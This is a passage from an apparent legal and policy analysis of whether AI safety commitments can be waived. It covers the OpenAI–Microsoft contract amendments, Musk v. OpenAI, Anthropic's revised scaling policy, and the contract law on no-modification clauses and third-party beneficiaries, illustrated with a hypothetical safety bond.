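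On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract again, and Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The table shows the main changes.

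| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Continues | Ends |
| Cloud services for OpenAI's products | Some products only on Azure until AGI | Any provider |

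Both companies gained from the new terms. Microsoft no longer had to worry about an AGI declaration, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI could sell through Microsoft's competitors, and it capped its payments to Microsoft, which are 20 per cent of its revenue according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft said that the rapid pace of innovation required the partnership to change, and that the new terms were simpler and more predictable. That is plausible, since a contract worth billions is hard to plan around if it may change when a panel recognises AGI.

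The April amendment may also have settled a dispute. Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that involved Amazon's cloud business. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a challenge but took no legal action. No court decided whether the Amazon deal broke Microsoft's exclusive rights, but if it did, Microsoft gave up its claim in exchange for better financial terms.

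None of these changes waived a safety penalty, because Microsoft would have lost its licence without breaking a promise, and OpenAI had nothing to forgive. They are closer to the bank loan renegotiations that Roberts and Sufi studied, most of which had nothing to do with a breach. But they show that parties may rewrite or drop a term meant for a dramatic future event before the event happens. A bond that a developer would forfeit on reaching some dangerous capability could be vulnerable in the same way, especially if the two parties also do other business and can trade one term for another.

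OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but the public had no vote on the amendments to its agreement with Microsoft. ChatGPT users have sued Microsoft over a different part of the partnership, and even a complete victory would not have restored the AGI clause. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that they accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by tying it to Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration.

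### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it told the public that investors would receive a "capped return". The nonprofit would share in the profits only after investors had received their maximum, which an OpenAI representative later put at "north of $250 billion".

Each investment raised the total profit Microsoft could receive, although the limit fell from 20 times the amount invested to six times. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion and up to $12 billion on its next $2 billion. For the $10 billion it agreed to invest in January 2023, the limit started at $60 billion and would rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025, doubling in less than four years.

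The 2025 restructuring replaced these capped rights with ordinary shares. In a letter to employees that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors, and that ordinary shares would be simpler. In October, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26 per cent of the company.

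Whether the nonprofit lost by this depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old cap was fixed at $250 billion and that the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake never shrinks. If OpenAI returns $200 billion in total, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap and $52 billion from its shares. If OpenAI returns $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $750 billion under the cap and $260 billion from its shares. The two arrangements give it the same amount at about $340 billion, so the new one is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful and worse if AGI makes OpenAI extremely rich, which is the case the cap was meant for.

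The attorneys general of Delaware and California did have the power to object, because they supervise charities and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. OpenAI had planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but it abandoned that plan in May 2025 after pressure from regulators and critics, according to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025).

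Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object to OpenAI's revised plan, and listed the terms she had secured. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can order OpenAI to stop releasing a model. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which also promised to stay in the state.

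Unlike the mission statement they protect, these promises have an obligee. But OpenAI put up no money that it would lose by breaking them, and an attorney general who secured a term could later agree to relax it. California's wish to keep OpenAI in the state could make that more likely, just as concern for jobs led Oregon to settle its claim against Freightliner.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, argued that the donations had created a charitable trust. He said he gave the money on condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and publish its technology openly. He sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in August 2024, and accused Microsoft of helping them break the trust. Musk also owned xAI, a competing AI company, and OpenAI called the case "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's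 *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Musk had standing to challenge OpenAI's restructuring only if his donations had created a trust, according to Fortune (2025). Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question a "toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She added that the balance of fairness would favour Musk if there was a trust.

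OpenAI (2025) then asked the judge to rule that Musk could not enforce a trust at all. She refused in the January 2026 order. She explained that until 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", partly because relying on one official was impractical. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue a university that had failed to use a gift as agreed. An influential summary of American trust law once excluded donors who set up a trust from those who could enforce it, but its 2012 edition expressly includes them.

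OpenAI also objected that Musk had given the money through intermediaries, which legally owned it before OpenAI did. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk could still sue, because the intermediaries had passed on the money as he advised. She left a trial to decide whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, and OpenAI's lawyer told the court that Musk had given the money without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026).

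The evidence was awkward for both sides. In November 2017 Brockman wrote privately that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, as its "cash cow".

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge accepted the verdict the same day. Their instructions required the jurors to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a trust. Musk had asked the court to award up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

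The time limit for the trust claim was three years. According to the Daily Journal, Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the profit cap. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk had also written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which made it harder for him to argue that he learned of the breach later.

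The time limit that Musk blamed for his loss, calling it a "calendar technicality" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), is a real problem for anyone challenging terms that a company changes little by little. The first change may look too small to be a breach, and an objector who waits until the breach is obvious may have missed the deadline.

Musk said he would appeal, but other parts of the case were unfinished, which normally delays an appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which covers events up to August 2026, reports that he had asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. She had not yet granted it, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only his intention to appeal. Only the first phase of the California case is closed, although Infobae described the case itself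 as closed. The second phase concerns competition law, including OpenAI's exclusive arrangements with Microsoft. A separate competition lawsuit by Musk's companies against OpenAI is due to go to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027.

As of December 2026, the ruling that a donor like Musk can sue stands, but no appeals court has reviewed it. It would not help an ordinary ChatGPT user, who never gave OpenAI a donation with conditions attached. The rights of third-party beneficiaries under a contract are a separate matter. Having a private enforcer also does not prevent renegotiation. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, and Musk, like any other plaintiff, could accept a deal and drop his claims.

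### Promises without an obligee

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, needed nobody's consent to rewrite its main safety commitment, whereas Microsoft had to give something up each time it wanted better terms from OpenAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it intends to take as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

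The case for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful competitor carries on. Anthropic also made new commitments to publish safety plans and risk reports. But a company is most tempted to skip its safeguards when a competitor is close behind, so the new exception applies when the pledge would have mattered most. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

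The change may have hurt Anthropic's reputation, but the company did not have to compensate anyone or get a waiver, because nobody had a right to enforce the promise. A company can withdraw this kind of promise by publishing a new version, unless a statute attaches a penalty, as some state AI laws now do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness, although the president signed it too. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that the companies would maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The Associated Press called this an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump, who vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no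 legal force. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it. If a company dismissed its auditor, the overseer could complain but could not collect a penalty.

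## Can a contract or statute forbid a waiver, and at what cost?

OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their contract whenever both wanted to. A developer and an agency could do the same with their bond, even if it contained a clause forbidding later changes. American courts treat such a clause as a term like any other, which the parties can agree to remove.

### Why two parties can undo their own ban

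Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, parties cannot by agreement prevent themselves from later changing their duties to each other. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, looked for an English or American case in which someone had asked a court to enforce a complete ban on amendments between two parties, and found none. Courts developed the rule in disputes over clauses that ban only unwritten changes.

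The best-known dispute is *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919). A company had sent an employee to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business, and barred both sides from waiving any term except in a signed document. Both sides also promised never to rely on an unwritten waiver. The employee bought a share in other claims nearby, and the company's president and general manager approved the purchase orally. The company later tried to take his profits.

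The New York Court of Appeals let him keep $27,300 in cash and the same face value in shares. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it," and applied this to the ban on unwritten waivers too.

Cardozo also made a narrower argument, which is more troubling for a safety bond. He reasoned that even if the ban on changes were valid, it did not apply, because the company had left the contract unchanged and only chosen not to use one of its remedies against the employee. An agency that never sends the bank a notice of breach also leaves the contract unchanged. A clause against amendments would not prevent this, even in a court willing to enforce it.

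Choosing another legal system is unlikely to help, since Davis knew of none that enforced a complete ban. He also considered a contract that sends disputes to an arbitrator with instructions to enforce the ban, but the parties could amend the arbitration clause as well. Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, note that the civil codes used in much of the world discourage renegotiation more than American law does, which is weaker than a ban.

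### Why a writing requirement hardly helps

Courts are more willing to enforce a clause that requires changes to be in writing. Under the New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (2025), a signed agreement for the sale of goods that contains such a clause cannot be changed in any other way. A safety bond is not a sale of goods, but New York has a similar statute for contracts in general. Other states have adopted the same sales rule, and the North Carolina General Assembly's *Modification, rescission and waiver* includes the important qualification that an unwritten change, though invalid as a modification, can still operate as a waiver.

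English law is stricter. In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), a company had rented office space in London for twelve months and fallen behind on its payments. Lascelles (2018) explains that it orally agreed with the office provider to pay less, and later, than the contract required. The contract allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed, so the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the oral agreement was not binding.

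The judges disagreed about how far the clause could restrict the parties. According to Legal 500 (2018), Lord Briggs thought that the parties could first agree to remove the clause, even orally if that was clearly what they meant, and then change the rest. The majority held that an oral agreement could not remove it, but left an exception for people who had relied on an informal change. Shoosmiths' *Supreme Court upholds no oral modification clause* explains that such a person would need more than the informal agreement itself. They would also need words or conduct that clearly represented the change as valid without the required document.

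American courts are probably more willing to make exceptions of this kind. *The Law of Contract and the Concept of Change* (Snyder) reviews decades of cases and concludes that nobody could realistically expect courts to uphold a writing requirement against a person whose reliance on an informal change was reasonable and important. *The Tension Between the Real and the Paper Deal* (Finkelstein and Lifshitz, 2022) proposes that enforcement depend partly on whether the parties were sophisticated and equally powerful. A large AI developer and a government agency would probably count as sophisticated, so they could expect little sympathy if they ignored their own clause.

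But if both parties want to let the developer off, they can comply with it by signing a one-page document the same afternoon. The missing signature mattered in the London case because the office provider resisted the new schedule.

A writing requirement protects the agency against a developer that claims an official excused it over the telephone. The contract can also specify which official must sign, so that a junior employee cannot waive $100 million. A written waiver leaves a record that journalists or a legislature can find, but none of these measures stops the head of the agency from signing one.

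### Should courts enforce a complete ban?

Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that at least sophisticated parties should be free to write a contract they cannot modify. Jolls sees a contract as not only each party's commitment to the other, which is the usual view, but also a joint commitment by both, which may leave them better off even though both will later want to change the terms.

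Schwartz and Scott's example resembles Maskin and Moore's, in which the buyer refuses a better product in order to renegotiate its price. A seller can spend $12 on an improvement that has an 80 per cent chance of raising a product's value to the buyer from $20 to $40. Nobody can prove the spending or the value in court. Under the contract, the seller pays the buyer $12 at the start and later names a price equal to the product's value.

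But a buyer who receives a $40 product can do better by rejecting the price, returning the $12 and bargaining the price down to $20. A seller who foresees this does not invest. If courts enforced a ban on amendments, a judge could see that the buyer had returned the $12 and paid a new price of $20. The judge would infer that the product was worth $40 and order the buyer to pay another $20.

This remedy depends on a seller who wants the missing $20 and will sue for it. After a breach of a safety bond, the developer will not sue to restore its own penalty. The agency might sue if it gets to keep the penalty. Suppose it had accepted $20 million in return for releasing the developer from the full $100 million. If a ban made the release void, the agency could still claim the other $80 million. A developer that knew this would not pay for a release, so the ban would prevent the agency from selling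 waivers.

Under a ban on waivers, the agency could still choose not to collect a bond, but the developer would be less secure. Without a valid release, a stricter head of the agency could revive the claim until the legal time limit ran out, normally six years for a contract in New York.

Davis doubts that many parties want to ban renegotiation. He found hardly any contracts in which two parties had tried to exclude every amendment. There are partial examples in professional sport. The National Basketball Association's 1999 agreement with its players barred them and their teams from renegotiating contracts between March and June, and the National Hockey League later appeared to forbid renegotiation entirely. But Davis notes that many of the basketball rules may have existed mainly to stop teams from evading the league's salary limits.

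The lack of examples could mean that lawyers do not draft clauses they expect courts to ignore. Davis replies that parties could already get much the same effect through a trust, and do not seem to use one for this purpose. He suggests that they may be reluctant because they value flexibility, trust each other's reputation, or expect courts to strike down extorted changes. Asking for an unchangeable contract can also reveal something that weakens a party's bargaining position. For example, a customer who asks for one may seem to have few other suppliers.

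This evidence is of limited use for safety bonds because Davis studied contracts whose benefits go mostly to the people who sign them. The public benefits from an AI developer's caution but does not sign the bond, so the two signatories may want a less rigid bond than would be good for the public.

Courts may have reason not to enforce a ban on renegotiation, even if two informed parties want one. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, models an employer who hires a worker for a two-stage project. In each stage, hard work costs the worker $1 million and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent. A success is worth $10 million to the employer. (The probabilities and the cost of effort follow Schmitz's numerical example, but the value of a success is invented.) Hard work in both stages would produce the largest total gain. But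 the employer cannot see how hard the worker works, and the worker has no savings to pay a fine with, so the employer has to motivate the worker with bonuses.

If courts enforce the ban, the employer can threaten to offer no second bonus when the first stage fails. This gives the worker an extra reason to avoid failure, so the employer can pay a smaller bonus for the first stage. Once the first stage has failed, both would gain by restoring the second bonus, and only the ban prevents them from doing so.

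| | Ban enforced | Ban not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's average gain | $12.4 million | $12.0 million |
| Worker's average gain | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | $13.4 million | $14.0 million |

The employer will therefore ask for the ban, and the worker will accept it because the job still pays more than no job, even though the ban reduces their combined gain. Schmitz also shows that a ban can increase the combined gain. If a success were worth only $6 million and the employer had another project that would earn $6 million, the employer would hire the worker only if courts enforced the ban. The combined gain would then be about $7.3 million instead of $6 million.

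Schmitz's objection depends on the worker having no money. If the worker could pay a large sum at the outset, the worker and employer would choose whichever contract produced the largest total gain and divide it between them. The objection is therefore weak for a developer with billions in cash, but stronger for a start-up that cannot afford to turn down a government licence or a large customer.

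Neither Schmitz nor Schwartz and Scott count harm to outsiders, which Schwartz and Scott leave to environmental and competition law. A safety bond exists largely to protect outsiders, so the case for preventing waivers is stronger than in their examples.

A contract that nobody can change can also harm outsiders. Davis describes a seller whose customers must pay a penalty if they switch to a new competitor. If the parties can renegotiate, they will usually reduce the penalty when a cheaper competitor appears. Landeo and Spier (2015), in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*, found in an experiment that sellers proposed the lowest penalties available to them when renegotiation was possible. If courts enforced every ban on waivers, two leading AI developers could post bonds with each other, promising not to release cheap models before a year of joint testing, and use safety as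 an excuse to keep prices high. Competition authorities could challenge such an agreement, but they would have to work out which part was really about safety.

### Can a statute do better?

A legislature can make a right impossible to sign away. In *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a night watchman had signed a release when his employer paid him overdue overtime, although federal law also entitled him to an equal sum in damages. The US Supreme Court let him sue for the damages despite the release, because employers could otherwise use their bargaining power to defeat the law. Another federal statute, the Trust Indenture Act, protects individual bondholders' right to payment.

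Disregarding the watchman's signature was enough because he wanted his money, but a public agency may not want to collect. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review a federal agency's refusal to enforce the law, partly because the agency has to decide how to use its limited resources. A statute that voided every waiver of a safety bond could therefore still leave the agency free not to collect.

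The court accepted that Congress could limit this discretion by giving an agency clear instructions. It contrasted the case with a union election law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue after finding probable cause of a violation. A legislature could likewise require an agency to claim a bond within thirty days of finding a breach. But the agency would still have to make the finding, and a lenient agency could decide that a preview for two hundred customers was not a deployment. European law obliged the Commission to propose fines for Spain and Portugal, but the resulting fine was zero.

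The state AI laws leave more room for waiver. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks certain rules, including by failing to follow its own published safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires the attorney general to bring a case. In New York, a general statute lets the attorney general accept a company's written promise to stop a violation instead of suing.

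With fines this small, waiver is hardly the main problem. The hypothetical developer gained $60 million by launching early, so even a guaranteed $1 million fine would do little to deter it. California also lets a developer change its framework on its own initiative, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. A developer that expects to break a promise can therefore weaken it first, so that there is no violation and no penalty for the attorney general to waive.

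### What rigidity costs

A bond that nobody can change will sometimes punish the wrong conduct. Suppose the developer discovers that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model it has released. It has a corrected version ready, but the bond forbids it to deploy any new model before the evaluator reports. The developer must leave the dangerous version in use for six weeks, withdraw it from customers who may depend on it, or pay $100 million to release the safer one. The agency would want to permit the release, but a complete ban on waivers would prevent it from doing so.

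Tests also become outdated. A bond signed this January might name a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In two years, every new model might pass or fail that test for reasons unrelated to danger, and evaluators might have a better one. A rigid bond would still make the developer pay for the useless test, without giving it any reason to run the better one.

Davis doubts that careful drafting can remove such problems. For example, the parties may want to allow changes after an "unusually severe" economic downturn but be unable to define one in advance. Narrow exceptions will miss some emergencies, and broad ones can also excuse a developer in no real difficulty.

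Forfeiting the bond can also make a company less safe, because a start-up that loses most of its cash may dismiss its safety team before its sales staff. But the bond works because companies fear losing the money, so the agency cannot promise in advance to spare any company that would suffer badly. For such a company, a smaller bond set at the outset would be better than a large one that the agency will be reluctant to collect.

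Developers would weigh these risks before signing. If a developer expected a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 million through no fault of its own, the bond would cost it $10 million on average even if it intended to comply. It would sign only if the licence or the customers' trust was worth more than that. Choi and Triantis (2026) argue that the prospect of later changes can persuade companies to enter long-term contracts earlier, particularly if they expect their bargaining position to improve. If a safety bond is voluntary, a complete ban on waivers might lead some developers to delay signing or never sign.

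Other developers might accept too much rigidity to prove they are serious. Davis notes that a company may offer an unchangeable contract to show good faith even when both sides would be better off with a flexible one. A developer that refused such a bond after its competitors had signed could look as if it was planning a breach, even if it was only worried about outdated tests.

### Amendments before a breach, but no waivers after it

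One compromise is to let the parties amend the bond before a breach, after public notice and a delay, but bar the agency from forgiving a breach once it happens. Most useful changes could probably still be made under this rule, since most of the loan renegotiations that Roberts and Sufi studied had nothing to do with a breach. Before a breach, the threat of forfeiture can also still prevent the conduct it targets, so an agency that cares about the evaluation has a reason to refuse to weaken it.

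The parties would need a statute to forbid a waiver effectively, because they could agree to delete a contract clause that forbade it. The New York Court of Appeals' *Rodgers v. Rodgers* (1923) confirms that parties may cancel a contract before any breach, and contract law does not stop the agency from giving up its claim after one.

Suppose a statute voids any release after a breach and requires the agency to claim the bond. An amendment takes effect 60 days after the agency publishes it and covers only launches after that date. The developer wants to launch on 1 September, and each week of delay costs it $10 million. The table shows the outcome in three scenarios.

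| Situation | Amendment published | Earliest launch under it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator needs six more weeks | 1 September | 31 October | The developer waits for the report on 13 October, at a cost of $60 million |
| The developer plans months ahead to skip the evaluation | 1 July | 30 August | The developer launches on 1 September without a report |
| A flood delays the report until mid-December | 1 September | 31 October | The developer waits for the amendment, at a cost of about $86 million |

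When the evaluator needs six more weeks, the report will arrive before an amendment could permit a launch without it, so the developer does better to wait for the report. Launching at once would cost it $100 million. The delay in amending also protects the agency from pressure. The developer may threaten to launch anyway and embarrass the agency, which dislikes collecting from it, but the agency cannot give it immediate permission.

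Notice and delay do not stop a developer that plans its breach in advance. In July it can blame a shortage of evaluators without mentioning that it wants to launch before a competitor. If the agency values the evaluation at $30 million, as in the earlier August example, a favour worth slightly more could secure its consent. The developer would then launch lawfully in September, and the bar on waivers would never apply. Public notice gives critics time to object, but the agency may be free to ignore them.

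The agency could counter with an amendment that lets the developer launch first but requires it to complete the evaluation within 60 days, keep the $100 million at stake and withdraw the model if it fails. A developer that is only short of time should find this attractive. One that expects alarming results gains much less, because it may have to withdraw the model soon after launch. The public would still be exposed to an untested model for up to 60 days, so the offer would be unsuitable if a dangerous model could do irreversible harm in that time.

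A longer delay would catch more planned breaches, but it would also hurt the developer whose evaluator had been flooded. If amendments took 180 days, that developer would have to wait for the report in mid-December, which would cost about $150 million, or launch and lose $100 million. It would launch, although neither side wanted a forfeiture. The parties could avoid this by naming a second evaluator in the original terms. They could also allow urgent corrections to a released model, provided someone other than the developer confirms the flaw.

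The bar on waivers has a drawback when a breach continues over time. In the earlier example of a bond that forfeits $2 million a day, the agency could no longer forgive what was already due in return for an immediate end to the breach. The parties could instead write a discount into the original terms, so that any developer that withdraws its model within three weeks gets half the money back. A developer can count on this discount when it decides whether to breach, so the remaining penalty has to be large enough to deter it.

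The parties may also disguise a waiver. Davis warns that they can present a change to a contract as a separate transaction. For example, an agency could collect the $100 million in October and pay the developer $90 million for safety research in December. A statute could forbid such payments for several years, but the agency might then lose access to researchers it needs.

Genuine disputes are harder to handle. If the law forbids the agency to settle, it must take every doubtful case to trial or drop it by finding that no breach occurred. If the law allows settlements, the two sides can invent a dispute and settle it for a small sum. American wage law offers a possible model. Workers can validly settle some claims under Department of Labor supervision, and many courts will approve a fair settlement of a genuine dispute.

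A judge could review a bond settlement in the same way. If the agency had an even chance of proving that the preview was a deployment, then, ignoring legal costs, a payment of about $50 million would match the odds, and one of $20 million would need a good explanation. The statute would have to let the judge reject a settlement that was too low. In the Boeing case, Judge O'Connor found the government's fear of losing at trial unserious, but he had no power to refuse to dismiss the charge for that reason.

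## Can a third-party beneficiary prevent a waiver?

An agency can waive its own claim to a bond, but it can't always waive someone else's. Suppose the developer in the invented bond agrees that if it launches a model without an evaluation, the $100 million will go to a safety charity instead of the agency, and that the charity may claim the money directly from the bank. The charity is then a third-party beneficiary, meaning that it did not make the contract but has a legal right to enforce a promise in it. If the head of the agency forgives the September launch, the charity can still collect.

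The charity could also agree to forgive the launch in exchange for payment. The price is likely to be high after a breach but may be very low before one.

### When the parties lose control of the promise

A third party can benefit from a contract without being able to enforce it. A hotel beside a planned stadium will lose business if the builder abandons the project, but it has no claim against the builder. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a third party can sue only if it is an intended beneficiary. Broadly, the person who obtained the promise must have meant to benefit the third party, and letting it sue must fit what both parties to the contract intended. A charity named in the bond would easily qualify, but a hospital that later suffered a cyberattack probably would not, even though the promised tests are partly meant to protect institutions like it.

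An intended beneficiary can still lose its right. Under section 311 of the Restatement, the developer and the agency can agree to cancel or change that right. They lose this power once the charity, before learning of the change, sues on the promise, accepts it at either party's request, or materially changes its position in justified reliance on it. Hiring staff to monitor the developer's launches might count as reliance.

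The parties can also give up this power at the start by writing into the bond that nobody may change the charity's right without its consent. Two parties can always undo their own ban on amendments, but only for the duties they owe each other. If the agency took $20 million in October for a release that did not bind the charity, then under section 311 the charity could claim that $20 million from the agency and the other $80 million from the developer.

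The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 has similar rules for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under section 2, the parties need the third party's consent to cancel or alter its right once it has told the promisor that it assents, or once it has relied on the promise and the promisor knows this or should have foreseen it. Nobody has to request the assent, so the charity could write to the developer on the day the bond takes effect. But the contract can set different conditions for consent or remove the need for it, and English commercial contracts often exclude third-party rights altogether.

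The bank also has to accept a notice of breach from the charity, because otherwise the agency could block the payment by doing nothing.

### Contracts with the government

American courts are warier of beneficiaries who sue over government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the US health department that capped the prices they could charge certain hospitals and clinics. Santa Clara County in California, which ran some of these facilities, sued as a beneficiary of the agreements, alleging that Astra and eight other manufacturers had overcharged them.

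The Supreme Court rejected the suit. The agreements were standard, non-negotiable forms that recorded the manufacturers' duties under a federal statute. Congress had given the hospitals and clinics no right to sue under the statute, so the court would not let them enforce the same duties by suing on the agreements. It also thought scattered lawsuits would interfere with the department's central control of the programme.

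If Congress required every large AI developer to sign a standard bond promising to obey federal testing rules, a charity might face the same objection. The charity would have a better chance if the developer had negotiated the bond, and if the bond contained duties found in no statute and expressly allowed the charity to sue. The safest course would be for Congress to put the charity's right to sue in the statute.

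### What would it cost to buy the charity's consent?

A third party may sell its consent cheaply, as Schelling's example of the house buyer's bet showed. Hart and Moore raised the same objection, as did Dewatripont and Maskin, and Davis describes it as widely recognised.

This objection is strong when the outsider receives money only if the parties change their contract. Suppose the forfeited $100 million goes to the treasury, and the agency would waive it for nothing. To prevent the waiver, the bond requires the developer to pay the charity $150 million if the agency grants one. The developer will not seek a waiver on those terms, because a forfeiture would cost it only $120 million, including the $20 million of extra damage assumed earlier.

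But then the charity gets nothing, so it would be better off accepting even $1 million from the developer to give up its right. If the developer keeps four-fifths of the gain from any deal, as assumed earlier, the charity would settle for $24 million. The developer made $60 million by launching early, so it still comes out $36 million ahead.

Sharing the right among several charities does not solve the problem by itself. Boukouras (2014), in *Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims*, considers two parties who issue claims that pay out only if they renegotiate. If the parties know how many claims exist, they can offer to buy them all for almost nothing. Each holder accepts, because a single refusal would stop the renegotiation and leave every claim worthless.

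Boukouras's remedy is to hide the number of claims. The parties could print a large batch, destroy a random handful without counting them, and give the rest away in a marketplace. They could then never be sure they had bought back every claim, and one missing claim could cost them more than they would gain by renegotiating. The idea is ingenious, but a safety agency might struggle to explain it to a legislature. The holders would also have to discover and prove a waiver, which is difficult when the agency waives the penalty by not sending a notice.

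The charity is much harder to buy off if the breach itself entitles it to the money. After the September launch, it can collect $100 million whether or not anyone wants to change the contract. Like the agency that kept the money in the earlier model, it would accept no less than $95 million and would settle for $100 million, so the bond still deters the developer.

Doubt about whether a breach occurred weakens the penalty more than the charity's willingness to settle does. If the charity had only an even chance of proving that a preview was a deployment, its claim would be worth $45 million after $5 million in costs, and the developer would pay at most $60 million to settle it. They would agree on about $48 million, which is less than the developer gained by launching.

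### A release bought before the breach

The developer can pay less by approaching the charity in August, before any breach. If the bond works, the developer will wait for the evaluator and the charity will receive nothing, so a charity interested only in money should accept almost any offer. If the agency does not object, the developer can buy a release for $12 million and launch in September.

| Arrangement and timing | Least the charity would accept ($ million) | Likely price ($ million) | Developer's net gain from launching ($ million) |
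|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only on a waiver, after the breach | 0 | 24 | +36 |
| Payment on breach, after the breach | 95 | 100 | −40 |
| Payment on breach, before the breach | 0 | 12 | +48 |

The $12 million price assumes the charity knows that the developer would otherwise wait, which it may not. In the earlier August example, half of all developers would lose $60 million by waiting, and the other half would lose $150 million and launch anyway. A charity that cannot tell them apart expects to collect $100 million half the time, so it will want at least $50 million for a release. That is much more than $12 million, but a developer that would lose $60 million by waiting is still better off paying $50 million.

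A charity that also cares about the evaluation may refuse to sell a waiver. If it sells for $60 million, the most the lower-cost developer would pay, it gains $60 million from that developer but loses an evaluation that would otherwise have happened. From a higher-cost developer, it gets $60 million instead of $100 million. On average, it loses by selling if it values the evaluation at more than $20 million. Wanting the money is enough reason for a beneficiary to insist on the penalty after a breach, but before a breach it helps a great deal if the beneficiary also wants the developer to keep its promise.

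The law could void releases that a beneficiary signs before a breach. American employment law has a similar rule. In *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974), the Supreme Court said that workers may settle an existing discrimination claim under federal civil rights law but cannot waive their rights in advance.

This reverses the earlier compromise for an agency, which allowed amendments before a breach but no waivers after it, because a charity is most likely to sell its consent cheaply before a breach, while an agency that does not value the money needs restraining afterward.

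A ban on early releases would still need an exception for cases where the evaluator is flooded. The agency could keep its power to move the deadline after public notice, and the charity could object but not accept payment for its consent. The rule against payment would be hard to enforce, because the developer could reward the charity with a donation the following year.

### Can the developer and the beneficiary conspire?

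A forfeiture would only move the $100 million from the developer to the charity, so it would not reduce their combined wealth. Together they gain $60 million from an early launch, and the bond does not deter them if they can agree beforehand how to share that gain.

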